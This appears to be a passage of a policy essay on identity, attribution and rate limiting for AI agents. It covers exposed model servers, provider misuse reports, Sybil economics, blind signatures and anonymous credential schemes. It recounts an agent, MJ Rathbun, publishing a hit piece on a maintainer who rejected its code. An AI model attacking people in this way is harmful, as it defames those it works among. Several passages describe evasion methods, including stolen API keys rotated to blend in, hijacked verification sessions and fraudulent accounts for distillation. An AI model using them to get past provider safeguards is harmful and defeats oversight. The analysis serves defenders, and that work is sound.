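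Blocklists pushed owners to close their mail relays because the spam came from the relay's own address. The comparison fails when a stranger borrows only a model. The target sees the stranger's address and never learns where the model was running, so it cannot blocklist the server. Only tool servers and whole agents, which act from the owner's address, would expose their owners to that pressure.

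That leaves hosting companies and internet providers, which can scan their own customers' servers. A cloud company can shut down an exposed server, but SentinelLABS points out that nobody has a similar power over a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS also could not identify the type of network for 16 to 19% of the servers. Warnings may also arrive too late, since 41.6% of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later.

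A login-free hosted agent is closer to a Tor exit than to an open relay, since its provider has agreed to serve strangers and can answer complaints. The provider would resemble an open relay only if it ran agents from its own IP addresses and neither limited nor monitored them. Brave's browsing agent doesn't fit that description, because websites receive the user's IP address.

### Do identity rules only move the abuse?

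Exposed servers strengthen the familiar objection that if companies require identification from users of hosted agents, abusers will switch to other models and the rules will burden only honest people. People can download an open-weight model and run it at home without permission, and those without a suitable computer can look for somebody else's open server.

The argument depends on how good the substitute is. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models are four to seven months behind leading closed ones at hacking seems to support the argument, but the finding concerns GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which need far more memory than a home computer has. The models that SentinelLABS found on exposed servers are much smaller. Using the best open-weight models usually means renting powerful computers or going through a company that hosts them, and both normally require an account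 and a payment.

Some people try to avoid that payment by using another person's account. Ollama can pass requests to larger models in the cloud, and about one in six of the inputs that Elzer and colleagues recorded were for such models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro. These visitors could have sent the same prompts to a small model on their own computers, but they apparently wanted a better one.

Criminals' spending also suggests that free models are a poor substitute for some purposes. SecurityBrief, summarising a Google report, says that underground demand for accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools has risen sharply and average prices more than doubled in 2026. Google Cloud describes attackers who register accounts automatically and use intermediaries to get anonymous access to premium models. They would have little reason to do this if a downloaded model worked as well.

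Every misuse case in Anthropic's report covering December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. So some abusers kept using a hosted service that could detect and ban them. But Anthropic can see only people who use its own models, so its records would not include those who had already moved to open-weight models.

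At least one operator did make the switch. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who in June 2026 ran an automated hacking tool on a free, exposed Ollama server, although the tool could also use commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every target was on a private practice network, so the case shows how easy it is to switch but not whether the replacement was good enough to break into a real company.

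The argument is therefore strongest for text, because a small model can write convincing spam and an identity check on chatbots would hardly slow down a spammer. It is weakest for breaking into well-defended networks, where a check still gives defenders a few extra months.

The 10,000 complaints are an intermediate case. A small model or even a script could produce them, so the customer could easily do without a hosted agent. But the complaints would then no longer come from the provider's addresses, so the broadband company could block them without also blocking the provider's other customers.

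Pushing abuse elsewhere can also create new victims. When spammers switched from open relays to infected home computers, households suffered. If a provider gives its strongest agents only to verified people, verified accounts become more valuable to steal, and their owners may get the blame for what the thieves do.

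## Tracing an agent's action to a person

Attribution means tracing an action to the agent that performed it and then to the agent's principal. An account usually stands between the two, so investigators have to link the action to an agent, the agent to an account, and the account to a person. If an account is stolen, its owner may be blamed for the thief's actions because investigators follow records that lead to the account.

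### From a web form to a name

Suppose a cloud agent books an appointment on a dentist's website under a false name, and the dentist loses an hour waiting for a patient who doesn't exist. The website's log holds the text of the booking, the time, and the IP address of the computer that sent it. Public registries list which organisation holds each block of addresses, and this address belongs to an AI provider. The dentist writes to the provider with the time, the IP address and the text.

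Thousands of agents may share that address, so the provider searches its tool call records for the one that sent this text to this site at this time. If it finds the call, it can see which session the call came from and which account started that session. The account record contains an email address, probably some sign-in addresses, and perhaps a payment card. The provider is unlikely to give these to a stranger, so the dentist would need a court order, and then perhaps another for the email company or card issuer, to get the name of whoever opened the account.

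If the agent had worked in the user's own browser, the dentist could skip the AI provider and seek an order against the user's internet company, though the website's log might not show that an agent was involved.

The table shows how far the dentist could get with a cloud agent under each class of access.

| What the user showed the provider | From agent to account | From account to person |
|---|---|---|
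| Nothing | Breaks, because there is no account | No account to start from, though the provider may have logged an IP address |
| An anonymous token | Breaks, because the provider knows only that some approved user was responsible | No account to start from |
| A pseudonymous account | Holds | Depends on whether the email address, card or sign-in address leads to anyone |
| An identity held in escrow | Holds | Holds once the escrow holder discloses the name through the set process |
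| A verified legal identity | Holds | Leads to the person the provider checked, who may not be the user |

The table leaves out the link from action to agent because the user's identity doesn't affect it. As with the false police tip, that link depends on whether the provider recorded what its agents did.

Suppose, for illustration, that the provider can match a form to an agent 90% of the time, the agent to an account 95% of the time, and the account to the right person 50% of the time. The chance of tracing the form to the right person is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 43%. An identity check improves only the last figure. If it raised that figure to 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 77%. But if the provider kept so few records that it could match only 10% of forms to an agent, the overall chance would be about 9% even with the identity check.

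In the original example, the provider can identify the account about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95), and identifying the account is enough to suspend it. The other failures leave the dentist with either no name or the name of an innocent person.

### Four kinds of accountability

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to hold agents accountable and argues that only one of them gives a harmed person a legal remedy.

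| Basis | How it works | Why it does or doesn't give a remedy, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Operators or the public can watch what agents do | Watching an agent doesn't establish who is legally responsible |
| Reputation | Agents have lasting public identities and track records | A bad reputation doesn't compensate anyone |
| Prevention | Limits and permissions block harmful actions | Some harm always gets through |
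| Attribution | A legal process can trace an action to a definite person or organisation | The harmed person has someone to take to court |

The claim covers actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, breach of contract and wrongful injury. He and colleagues regard the other three approaches as useful complements. They also set three conditions for attribution: the path must work when someone lawfully uses it, be closed to everyone else, and end at a specific person rather than a probable match.

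The authors have a stake in this conclusion. The paper describes a Chinese national system, planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026, that hides an agent's owner from businesses but lets the authorities trace them. The first author founded and runs Red Date Technology, which co-developed the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for state bodies that operate the system or check organisations' identities for it. The authors declare these ties in the paper and urge readers to weigh them.

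The argument that only attribution gives a remedy is sound if "remedy" means a judgment against the person behind the agent, since a court can't order an unknown person to pay. But harmed people can sometimes get compensation from someone else. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by motor insurers, compensates victims of untraced hit-and-run drivers. If "remedy" includes such compensation, the argument assumes that no insurer, fund or provider will pay.

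Attribution also does little to address small harms. He and colleagues acknowledge that under their design a victim can't find out who was responsible without starting a legal process. The dentist is unlikely to go to court over one lost hour, so a limit on how many bookings an agent can make would probably help more.

### The argument for requiring names

People who want providers to require names can argue that someone should have to answer when an agent causes harm, and that only an identity check at the start ensures that person can be found. On this view, providers should refuse to run agents for people who haven't shown who they are.

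Few people would dispute that somebody should answer for serious harm. He and colleagues write that countries already apply this principle to money by requiring companies that offer financial services remotely to identify their customers. But people can post a letter or put up a notice without showing identification, though both can hurt someone. The principle gives a stronger reason to identify the user of an agent that moves money than the user of one that fills in forms.

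The weaker premise is that an identity check ensures the person responsible can be found. This can fail when the name belongs to a straw person, someone who passes the check on another's behalf. He and colleagues expect their system to produce a market in such people, as other real-name systems have. A straw person needs to pass the facial check only once and can then register any number of agents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar tactic in a suspected job-fraud scheme, whose operators sought people in the United States to receive company laptops that others would then use remotely.

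Tracing an action through a stolen account leads to the account's owner, who never agreed to its use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Another criminal sent people to a copy of a company's identity-check page, which passed their details to the real one. The victims completed a genuine check, and the criminal took over the verified session.

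Even a correct name may be useless when the user is abroad. Anthropic linked a campaign against Ukrainian and European governments to Russian state espionage, but a Ukrainian court could hardly enforce a judgment against the people behind it. Countries have no agreements to recognise each other's agent identities, as He and colleagues point out. They also argue that a country with strong legal protections must not honour a tracing request from a country without them unless the request meets the first country's legal standards.

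Identity checks could still deter some people. Someone who sends a dentist false bookings out of spite probably hasn't bought a verified account or recruited someone to open one for them, and might stop if the account carried their name. But the checks would work best against amateurs, who do less damage, and worst against professional criminals and governments. This weakens the argument for requiring checks to prevent serious harm.

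### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under a policy that requires human contributors. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The AI Incident Database, which dates the incident to 11 February, lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

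Shambaugh could trace the post to an account by himself because GitHub publishes what each account does. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* uses that record to show that the account was active for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The post appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. Such a long stretch of activity makes it very unlikely that one person steered the agent throughout, but somebody could have been giving it instructions while it wrote the post.

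He couldn't trace the account to a person. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then subpoena Google, and even then might not have found anyone. He said there was "no infrastructure here to tie these actions to an identity".

Shambaugh asked people running agents with OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, to check whether the agent was theirs. He said the owner could reply anonymously if they proved control of it by posting a code from one of its accounts. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner came forward in mid-February without giving a name and called the project a "social experiment". The owner denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh finds the denial plausible, but nobody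 has confirmed it.

The owner was responsible for the agent's setup either way. Its instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down, and the owner let it run for six more days after the post appeared.

Shambaugh wants laws that make operators liable and traceable and require platforms to enforce this. He contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which published quotations from him that its reporter's AI tool had made up. Readers knew whom to blame, and the reporter apologised. This is a good argument for traceability, but a rule against login-free agents might not have helped here. The agent had a GitHub account with an email address behind it, and its owner probably had accounts with the companies that supplied its models. Shambaugh lacked a quick way to get from those accounts to their owner.

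Knowing the person's name might not have given him a legal remedy either. On his blog he called the post defamatory, but in March he told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous, because the false parts did not seriously damage his reputation. Most of all, he needed somebody to stop the agent, which GitHub could have done by suspending the account without knowing whose it was.

### Misuse that providers traced themselves

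An AI provider can see much more than Shambaugh could, because it has what its users typed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects misuse, works out who is responsible "where the evidence allows", and bans the accounts. Anthropic's 2026 report gives several examples, as do OpenAI's 2025 report and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

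| Provider | Misuse | Evidence that helped | Who the provider found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 70 fake local news sites, with articles in about 20 languages | The sites shared one hosting setup, which led to one account | A French advertising agency, but not the customers who paid it |
| Anthropic | Invented news aimed at rural Bangladesh | One custom program that sent requests in fixed batches | One unnamed person, who had used 29 accounts |
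| Anthropic | Propaganda for Iranian state bodies | Users mentioned their employers and produced documents with official branding | Three named institutions |
| OpenAI | Mass comments on politics in the Philippines | Sales pitches, and comments that matched posts on TikTok and Facebook | A named marketing company |
| OpenAI | Comments against data centres in the United States | Prompts in Chinese and an uploaded work report | Probably a Chinese technology company, which it did not name |
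| OpenAI | Suspected fraudulent job applications | Behaviour that resembled known North Korean schemes | Nobody; it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities |

These are the companies' own conclusions about cases they chose to publish, so they can't show how often tracing fails, but they do show what kind of evidence investigators use. The companies don't say that an identity document provided the breakthrough in any of these six cases. The Iranian users had registered with foreign phone numbers and hidden their locations, but gave themselves away by describing their jobs.

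The providers could ban accounts and recognise some returning users without knowing anyone's legal name. After OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Philippine comments, it used technical clues and the users' behaviour to detect several apparent attempts to return. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and built detection tools based on how the operation worked.

Evidence from outside the AI company also helps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp with starting an investigation into scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions an email address that someone used to open a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send fraudulent messages. In another case, OpenAI (2025) connected several accounts to one Russian-speaking operator and found posts about the work in a criminal group's Telegram channel. A pseudonymous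 account can therefore lead to a person if its details or contents match something elsewhere.

A login-free service would give investigators less evidence. If it kept users' requests, it could still look for repeated wording or code, but it would have no account linking one visit to the next. People with accounts can also try to keep their visits from being linked. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes malware developers who used temporary email addresses to open ChatGPT accounts for single sessions. OpenAI still found and banned a group of these accounts, although reports of the bans can't show how many others it missed.

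A lasting account may also have many people behind it. Anthropic investigated one that had helped write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A reseller was using the account to relay messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had sent tens of thousands in a few days. Suspending the account would cut them all off, at least until the reseller opened another. Verifying the account holder's identity would have revealed the reseller or a stand-in, not the customer who wanted the grant.

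In these cases, a lasting account and a record of its use were enough to stop the activity and often to link it to other accounts. Investigators sometimes also found the user's legal name, even though the user had not been asked for it at signup.

### Making the provider answer

The company that runs an agent could be held liable for the harm the agent causes. The dentist can find the company from its IP address, and the company is more likely than an unknown user to be able to pay. It could then decide what to require of its users. For example, it might let anyone use an agent that only reads web pages, but require an account before an agent submits forms and a name before it moves money. People harmed by an agent would always have someone to claim against, even when the user was anonymous, foreign or using a stolen account. Blocklists put similar pressure on the owners of open mail relays,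 who were easier to find than the spammers.

Liability could still end anonymous use, depending on the rule. A provider that had to pay for every harm might demand names from everyone, either to recover its losses or to deter careless users. If it had to pay only when it ignored complaints or failed to take reasonable precautions, it could instead protect itself with records, limits and quick responses to complaints.

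Provider liability also lets the guilty user escape. A spiteful person could send the dentist false bookings and leave the provider to pay. Honest customers would probably cover part of the cost through higher prices. Compensation from a company is a poor substitute for catching someone who commits a deliberate and serious crime, so the police would still need some way to trace users.

It is also unclear which company should pay. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several providers so that none of them could see everything the agent did. Each provider could reasonably argue that it had supplied only some of the text. The agent's software was open source and can run with models that people download, in which case there may be no provider at all. Shambaugh told Weiss that responsibility probably has to be shared among companies that make models, developers of agent software, and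 people who run agents, and that nobody yet has a strong answer on how to divide it.

Identity checks wouldn't reach an agent that runs without a provider. For agents that a company hosts, the law could hold the company responsible for harm or require it to collect names so that users can be held responsible. It could also combine the two, holding the company responsible for small and accidental harms and the user for serious crimes. A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to limit how much any one user can do, even if it never learns that user's name.

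## Limiting use without knowing the user

Rate limiting means capping how many requests or actions a user may make in a given period. To do this, a provider has to recognise which requests come from the same user, but it doesn't have to know who that user is. In one common design, each user can hold up to 20 credits. Each task uses one credit, and the provider adds a new one every 72 minutes. A user with all 20 credits can run 20 tasks in a burst, then one more every 72 minutes.

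Providers can also set a different limit for each type of action. An agent could let the customer with 10,000 complaints draft as many as the allowance permits but submit no more than three web forms a day.

Some limits work without recognising users. A provider could cap the number of forms its agents send to any one website, such as the broadband company's, at a combined 100 a day. But one spiteful customer could use up the allowance each morning and shut out everyone else, much as John Gilmore's slowed-down mail server delayed friends as well as spammers. So the provider would still want to limit each user.

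### What a limit can attach to

To limit each user, a provider needs something it can recognise on the user's next visit. Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox, points out that this thing must also be scarce, because otherwise an attacker can easily make more of it and start again with a full allowance.

| The limit attaches to | How one person gets several allowances | Who loses out unfairly |
|---|---|---|
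| Internet address | Renting other people's connections or using infected computers | People who share an address with a heavy user |
| Device | Resetting it, imitating it in software, or buying many cheap phones | People who share a device or use unapproved software |
| Phone number | Renting numbers that receive a single sign-up code | People without a phone of their own |
| Payment card | Using virtual, prepaid or stolen cards | People without a card |
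| Account | Opening or buying more accounts | Newcomers, if new accounts get less |
| Proof of unique personhood | Borrowing, buying or stealing other people's proofs | People who can't or won't complete the check |
| Anonymous token | Beating whatever check the issuer makes before giving out tokens | People who fail that check |

Websites have also relied on puzzles like those Cloudflare set for Tor visitors. Mozilla reports that AI systems now solve these faster and more reliably than people, so puzzles no longer make it hard to create extra identities.

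Devices are harder to fake when the manufacturer vouches for them, using code and secret keys built into the hardware. Apple has offered this since 2022. An approved device receives a small, renewable batch of one-time tokens, which websites can accept but can't use to link one visit to the next. In 2023, Google abandoned a similar proposal that would also have told websites which browser and operating system a visitor used.

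Mozilla objects that such schemes make access to the web depend on buying hardware from a few companies and running software they approve. Mozilla competes with Apple and Google, but the objection doesn't depend on its motives. Someone who installs their own operating system on an old laptop would fail the check despite doing nothing wrong.

### Many people behind one address

Every visitor to a login-free service has an internet address, so it is the easiest thing for the provider to count. But IPv4, the older and still common kind of address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Many internet companies therefore put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, a practice called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). Customers don't choose it and usually don't know about it.

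For *One IP address, many users* (2025), Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare collected more than 200,000 IP addresses that internet companies share among customers, 180,000 that belong to virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, and nearly 900,000 that are not shared on a large scale. They used most of these to train a program to tell the three kinds apart, and it classified 98% of the rest correctly.

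The program made it possible to compare how websites treat shared and unshared addresses. The median proportion of requests that appeared automated was almost the same for both, 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for unshared ones. The average was lower for shared addresses, 7% against 13.1%. Yet Cloudflare's customers, the owners of the websites, rate limited shared addresses three times as often, probably because hundreds of people making a few requests each from one address look like one person making far too many.

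The people affected live mostly in poorer countries. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, and Africa and South Asia now have the most internet users per address. Giotsas and Fayed also found more distinct browsers behind each shared address in Africa than on any other continent. If an AI provider allowed 20 free tasks a day per address, a family in Canada might have all 20 to itself, while several hundred strangers in Nigeria might have to share 20.

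Cloudflare's work makes it possible to recognise shared addresses, so a provider could give them a larger allowance. But an abuser behind the same address could use it too. IPv6, the newer kind of address, creates the opposite problem, because a home connection usually receives an enormous block of addresses. If a provider counted each one separately, the household could get a new allowance whenever it switched addresses, so the provider has to count the whole block as one.

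### What an extra identity is worth

In a Sybil attack, one person gets around a per-person limit by posing as many people. Suppose each identity may run *q* free tasks a day, the provider bans it after *L* days, and each task is worth *v* to the attacker. Each identity is then worth *q* × *L* × *v*, and the attack is profitable if an identity costs less than that.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an account allows 20 tasks a day for 10 days and each task is worth $0.05. The account is then worth $10 to an attacker, who would get back 20 times the price if accounts sold for $0.50 but lose $20 on each if they sold for $30.

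The provider can change any of these numbers except the value of a task. It could make the $0.50 account unprofitable by allowing less than one task a day, by banning each account within half a day, or by requiring something that costs more than $10 to obtain. Cutting the quota hurts honest users most, because each has one account, while an attacker can buy more. A service without logins is in the weakest position, because a new identity may need only a new internet address or a cleared browser.

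Attackers do buy identities on this scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. At the illustrative $0.05 an exchange, the average account would have been worth about $33, enough to cover even the $30 price, though any fees the companies paid to use Claude would reduce that.

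Anthropic says the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Comparing accounts exposed the campaigns by revealing shared payment methods, matching internet addresses, synchronised timing, and near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times. A per-account limit would have applied to each of these accounts separately, as if they belonged to different customers.

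This is Anthropic's own report on its competitors, and Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic summarises its evidence for naming particular companies but doesn't publish it. The number of accounts depends less on which companies were responsible, and it casts doubt on Mozilla's view that email addresses, phone numbers and free accounts are scarce enough to base a limit on. Though they may be scarce for a teenager, a company with a budget can get many of them.

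Economists described the general problem long before AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large community in which strangers deal with each other repeatedly and anyone can return under a new name. Cheats get a bad reputation, but they can escape it by changing names. Cooperation survives if established members treat every newcomer badly for a while, because a returning cheat then has to go through that treatment again. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, since nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

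AI providers similarly restrict newcomers by giving new accounts lower limits. Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers but keeps out people who would gain too little to justify paying it. The other is a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace. An intermediary could use encryption to issue these pseudonyms without learning which one belongs to whom.

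### How a blind signature hides the user

Most schemes of that kind rely on blind signatures, which David Chaum introduced in the 1980s. A blind signature lets an issuer sign something without seeing it. The usual comparison is an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer checks who is asking and signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto a slip of paper inside that the issuer never reads.

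A toy version uses small numbers, and every result below is the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. With these values, raising a number to the power of 3 and then to the power of 7 returns the original number, so anyone can use the 3 to check what the issuer signed with the 7.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a message | The user | None | 5 |
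| Hide it with a secret factor of 2 | The user | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Sign the hidden message | The issuer | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| Remove the factor | The user | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 14 |
| Check the signature | The website | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

The user sends the website the pair 5 and 14. The website cubes 14, gets 5, and concludes that the issuer signed the message. The user can divide out the factor of 2 because they cubed it before the issuer raised everything to the power of 7. The two operations cancel, which leaves the signature on 5 multiplied by 2.

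The issuer received a 7 and returned a 28. (The hidden message equals the issuer's secret number only by coincidence.) Suppose the website later shows the issuer the pair 5 and 14 and asks who received it. The issuer finds in its records a customer who sent a 7. But a customer with the message 2 and the factor 26 would also have sent a 7, received a 28, and ended up with the signature 29, which is valid because 29³ leaves a remainder of 2. Each of the 20 messages that work in this system has exactly one factor that turns it into 7. The issuer's record fits all of them equally well, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which message the customer had.

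Real systems use a number of about 617 digits in place of 33, and the message is a long random string. They also scramble the message in a fixed way before signing. Without that step, anyone could pick 14 as a signature, cube it, and present the remainder, 5, as a signed message without contacting the issuer. To stop people from using a token twice, the website keeps a list of the messages it has accepted. The issuer limits use, for example by signing no more than 100 tokens an hour for each account.

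### What a token still gives away

The mathematics hides the link between issuing a token and using it, but timing and a small number of customers can help reveal it. If only one person collects tokens at 3 a.m. and somebody uses one a minute later, the timing identifies them. Users can protect themselves by collecting tokens in batches well before they need them. A token also reveals more about its holder when the issuer has few customers, since a token from an issuer with only six must belong to one of those six people.

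The issuer could also identify customers by signing each one's tokens with a different secret number, since the public number that verifies a token would then match only one customer. To prevent this, users' software has to check that everyone receives the same public numbers. As with Kagi, the website may still receive the user's internet address along with the token.

A token also reveals that its holder met the issuer's conditions. If the issuer serves only doctors, or only subscribers to a particular newspaper, the website's operator learns that the visitor is one of them. Mozilla warns that a website able to check which of many issuers a person has used could combine the results into a profile unique to that person.

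### From tokens to refillable credentials

Privacy Pass, the standard way to use such tokens on the web, began in 2018 as a way to spare Tor users from Cloudflare's puzzles. A user solved one puzzle, received several tokens, and used them on later visits. Mozilla lists Apple, Google's Chrome browser and Kagi among those now using the protocol for their own services. In each case, a few parties have agreed in advance who issues tokens and who accepts them.

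Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes extending the idea to AI agents. The user would log in to the AI company, which would vouch for a limited number of tokens, and the agent would spend one with each request to a website. A pizzeria could then refuse one user's flood of orders without blocking everyone else who uses the same AI company. The AI company would have a reason to limit its approvals, because the token issuer could stop trusting it if it approved too many. The user would be anonymous to the pizzeria but not to the AI company.

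Cloudflare found three drawbacks in ordinary tokens. Issuing each one takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for a thousand requests. A user can't safely spend the same token at two websites, because the sites could compare records. And nobody can cancel a token once it has been issued, so a user caught attacking a website can continue until their batch of tokens runs out.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, worked on two replacements. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes one of them, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC). A user can show the same ARC up to a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. After dealing with the issuer once, the user can make many requests in parallel.

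The IETF's working group abandoned ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), it did so because it had found no attractive version whose uses would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer. Slides from May, published by the IETF (2026), explain the weakness. For each use, the software calculates a tag from the sum of a secret that never changes and a small number that does. Ordinary computers can't work backwards from the tag, but a large quantum computer could recover the sum. Two tags whose sums lie close together would then almost certainly come from the same person. Nobody has such a computer yet, but anyone who keeps today's tags could test them later. Blind signatures of the kind in the toy example don't have this weakness, because the issuer's record fits every possible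 message.

The other replacement, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), works more like a prepaid card. The credential contains a balance that the website can't read. On each visit, the user's software proves that the balance is high enough, and the website deducts the credits used and returns a fresh credential with the new balance, which it can't connect to the old one. A website that detects an attack can block the user, without ever identifying them, by not returning a credential. The user has to wait for each new credential before making another request, which slows down an agent trying to do many things at once. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* counts this as an advantage for rate limiting and reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents. ACT was still a draft in February 2026.

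### Borrowing trust from another company

A login-free AI service cannot limit use per account, so it would need another party to vouch for its visitors. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would allow this. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (2026), Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are building PACT together.

Mozilla describes how it would work. Suppose a woman pays for a VPN, and the company gives her browser a few endorsements. When she visits a shop's website, her browser swaps an endorsement for a credential that, like ACT, holds a hidden balance. The shop learns that one of the companies it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. The shop raises her balance if she behaves well and lowers it if she doesn't. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, or the company that runs the agent could vouch for it.

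In principle, an AI provider could take the shop's place and offer an agent without a login to anyone whom a phone company, a bank or a newspaper had endorsed. The provider would be able to limit each person's use without having a list of users.

The Sybil formula shows why hiding the source of an endorsement is a problem. A website that can't tell a bank's endorsement from that of a free email service has to give both the same starting allowance, so attackers will use whichever source is cheapest. If that is a $0.50 account, the endorsements from banks add no protection. Mozilla suggests that websites could use encrypted statistics to identify which sources produce the most abuse and drop them, without learning which source any one visitor used.

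PACT is still a plan, and websites could not use it at the end of July 2026 (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). Earlier that month, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier submitted a draft of a closely related design to the IETF, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026). A second July draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would let websites set limits for automated visitors without linking a request to a particular sender.

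### One credential per person

A per-person limit needs a way to count people, and accounts, phones and subscriptions are poor substitutes for one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. An issuer, such as a government or another trusted institution, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder uses it under a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the issuer nor the services can link those pseudonyms, even if they cooperate.

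The pseudonym is computed from a secret in the credential and the name of the service, so each person has one fixed pseudonym at each service and a different one at every other. An AI provider could therefore give each person 20 free tasks a day and ban an abuser for good. This is close to the unreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick wanted. Honest newcomers would not have to accept worse treatment until they earned trust, because a cheat could no longer return as a newcomer.

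It would also make a ban much harsher. Someone banned by mistake couldn't open another account, and someone who loses the credential might have to wait for the issuer to replace it. The provider could link everything a person did on its service, so one message containing their name would identify them as the source of all the rest.

People can also sell or steal credentials. At 20 tasks a day and $0.05 a task, an unbanned credential is worth $365 a year to a buyer, and many people who never use AI would sell theirs for less. Adler and colleagues recognise the risk of theft and transfer, and suggest measures such as requiring holders to verify themselves again periodically. If a service accepts credentials from ten issuers, one person may also be able to hold ten. Even so, a market that must recruit real people to get more identities is much harder to expand than one that uses throwaway email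 addresses.

The best-known attempt is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. It has enrolled millions of people, enough to show that the technique works on a large scale but far too few for an AI provider to require it of everyone.

### Paying by the request

A provider could also drop the free allowance and charge for every task. The provider then doesn't have to recognise anyone, and an attacker gains nothing by posing as a thousand people if each has to pay full price.

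The web has had a status code 402, "Payment Required", since the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published x402, a protocol that uses the code to charge for requests. When an agent requests something, the server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent's software signs a payment, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and answers the request. The buyer needs a digital wallet but no account with the seller.

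Software developers can use x402 today, but large AI companies still mostly require accounts. x402 payments aren't fully anonymous. They usually appear on a public ledger under the wallet's address, and a company that sold the owner the currency may know the owner's identity. Blind signatures could hide the payer better, and Chaum invented them for that purpose, to create a digital equivalent of cash.

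Charging per request excludes people who can't pay or don't have a suitable wallet, and a free service may matter most to those who can't pay. A small charge also deters spam more than serious crime. Someone who sends 10,000 complaints at $0.05 each pays $500, while the UK AI Security Institute's median cost for breaking into its hardest test network was $168.

### The single harmful request

Quotas, tokens and prices all work by making large-scale use expensive, but some of the worst harm requires only one request. Claude had to submit only one form to send a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In the Sybil formula, a criminal who expects to gain $10,000 from one task still expects to profit whether the account costs $0.50 or $30, even if the provider bans it the next morning.

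Anonymous tokens also do not help anyone find the person responsible afterwards, as the dentist's false booking showed. A website that uses ACT can refuse to return the credential, but only if it notices the harm before it replies, and it still does not learn who the person is. A pseudonym that the person could not replace would at least keep them from coming back to the same service.

A designer could build in a way to trace a token back to its holder, which would turn the system into a form of identity escrow. But the signature in the toy example protects the user because nobody has the missing information. Anyone who had it could trace harmless uses as easily as harmful ones, and users would have to trust that person as Helsingius's users had to trust him.

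## What is lost when identity is required

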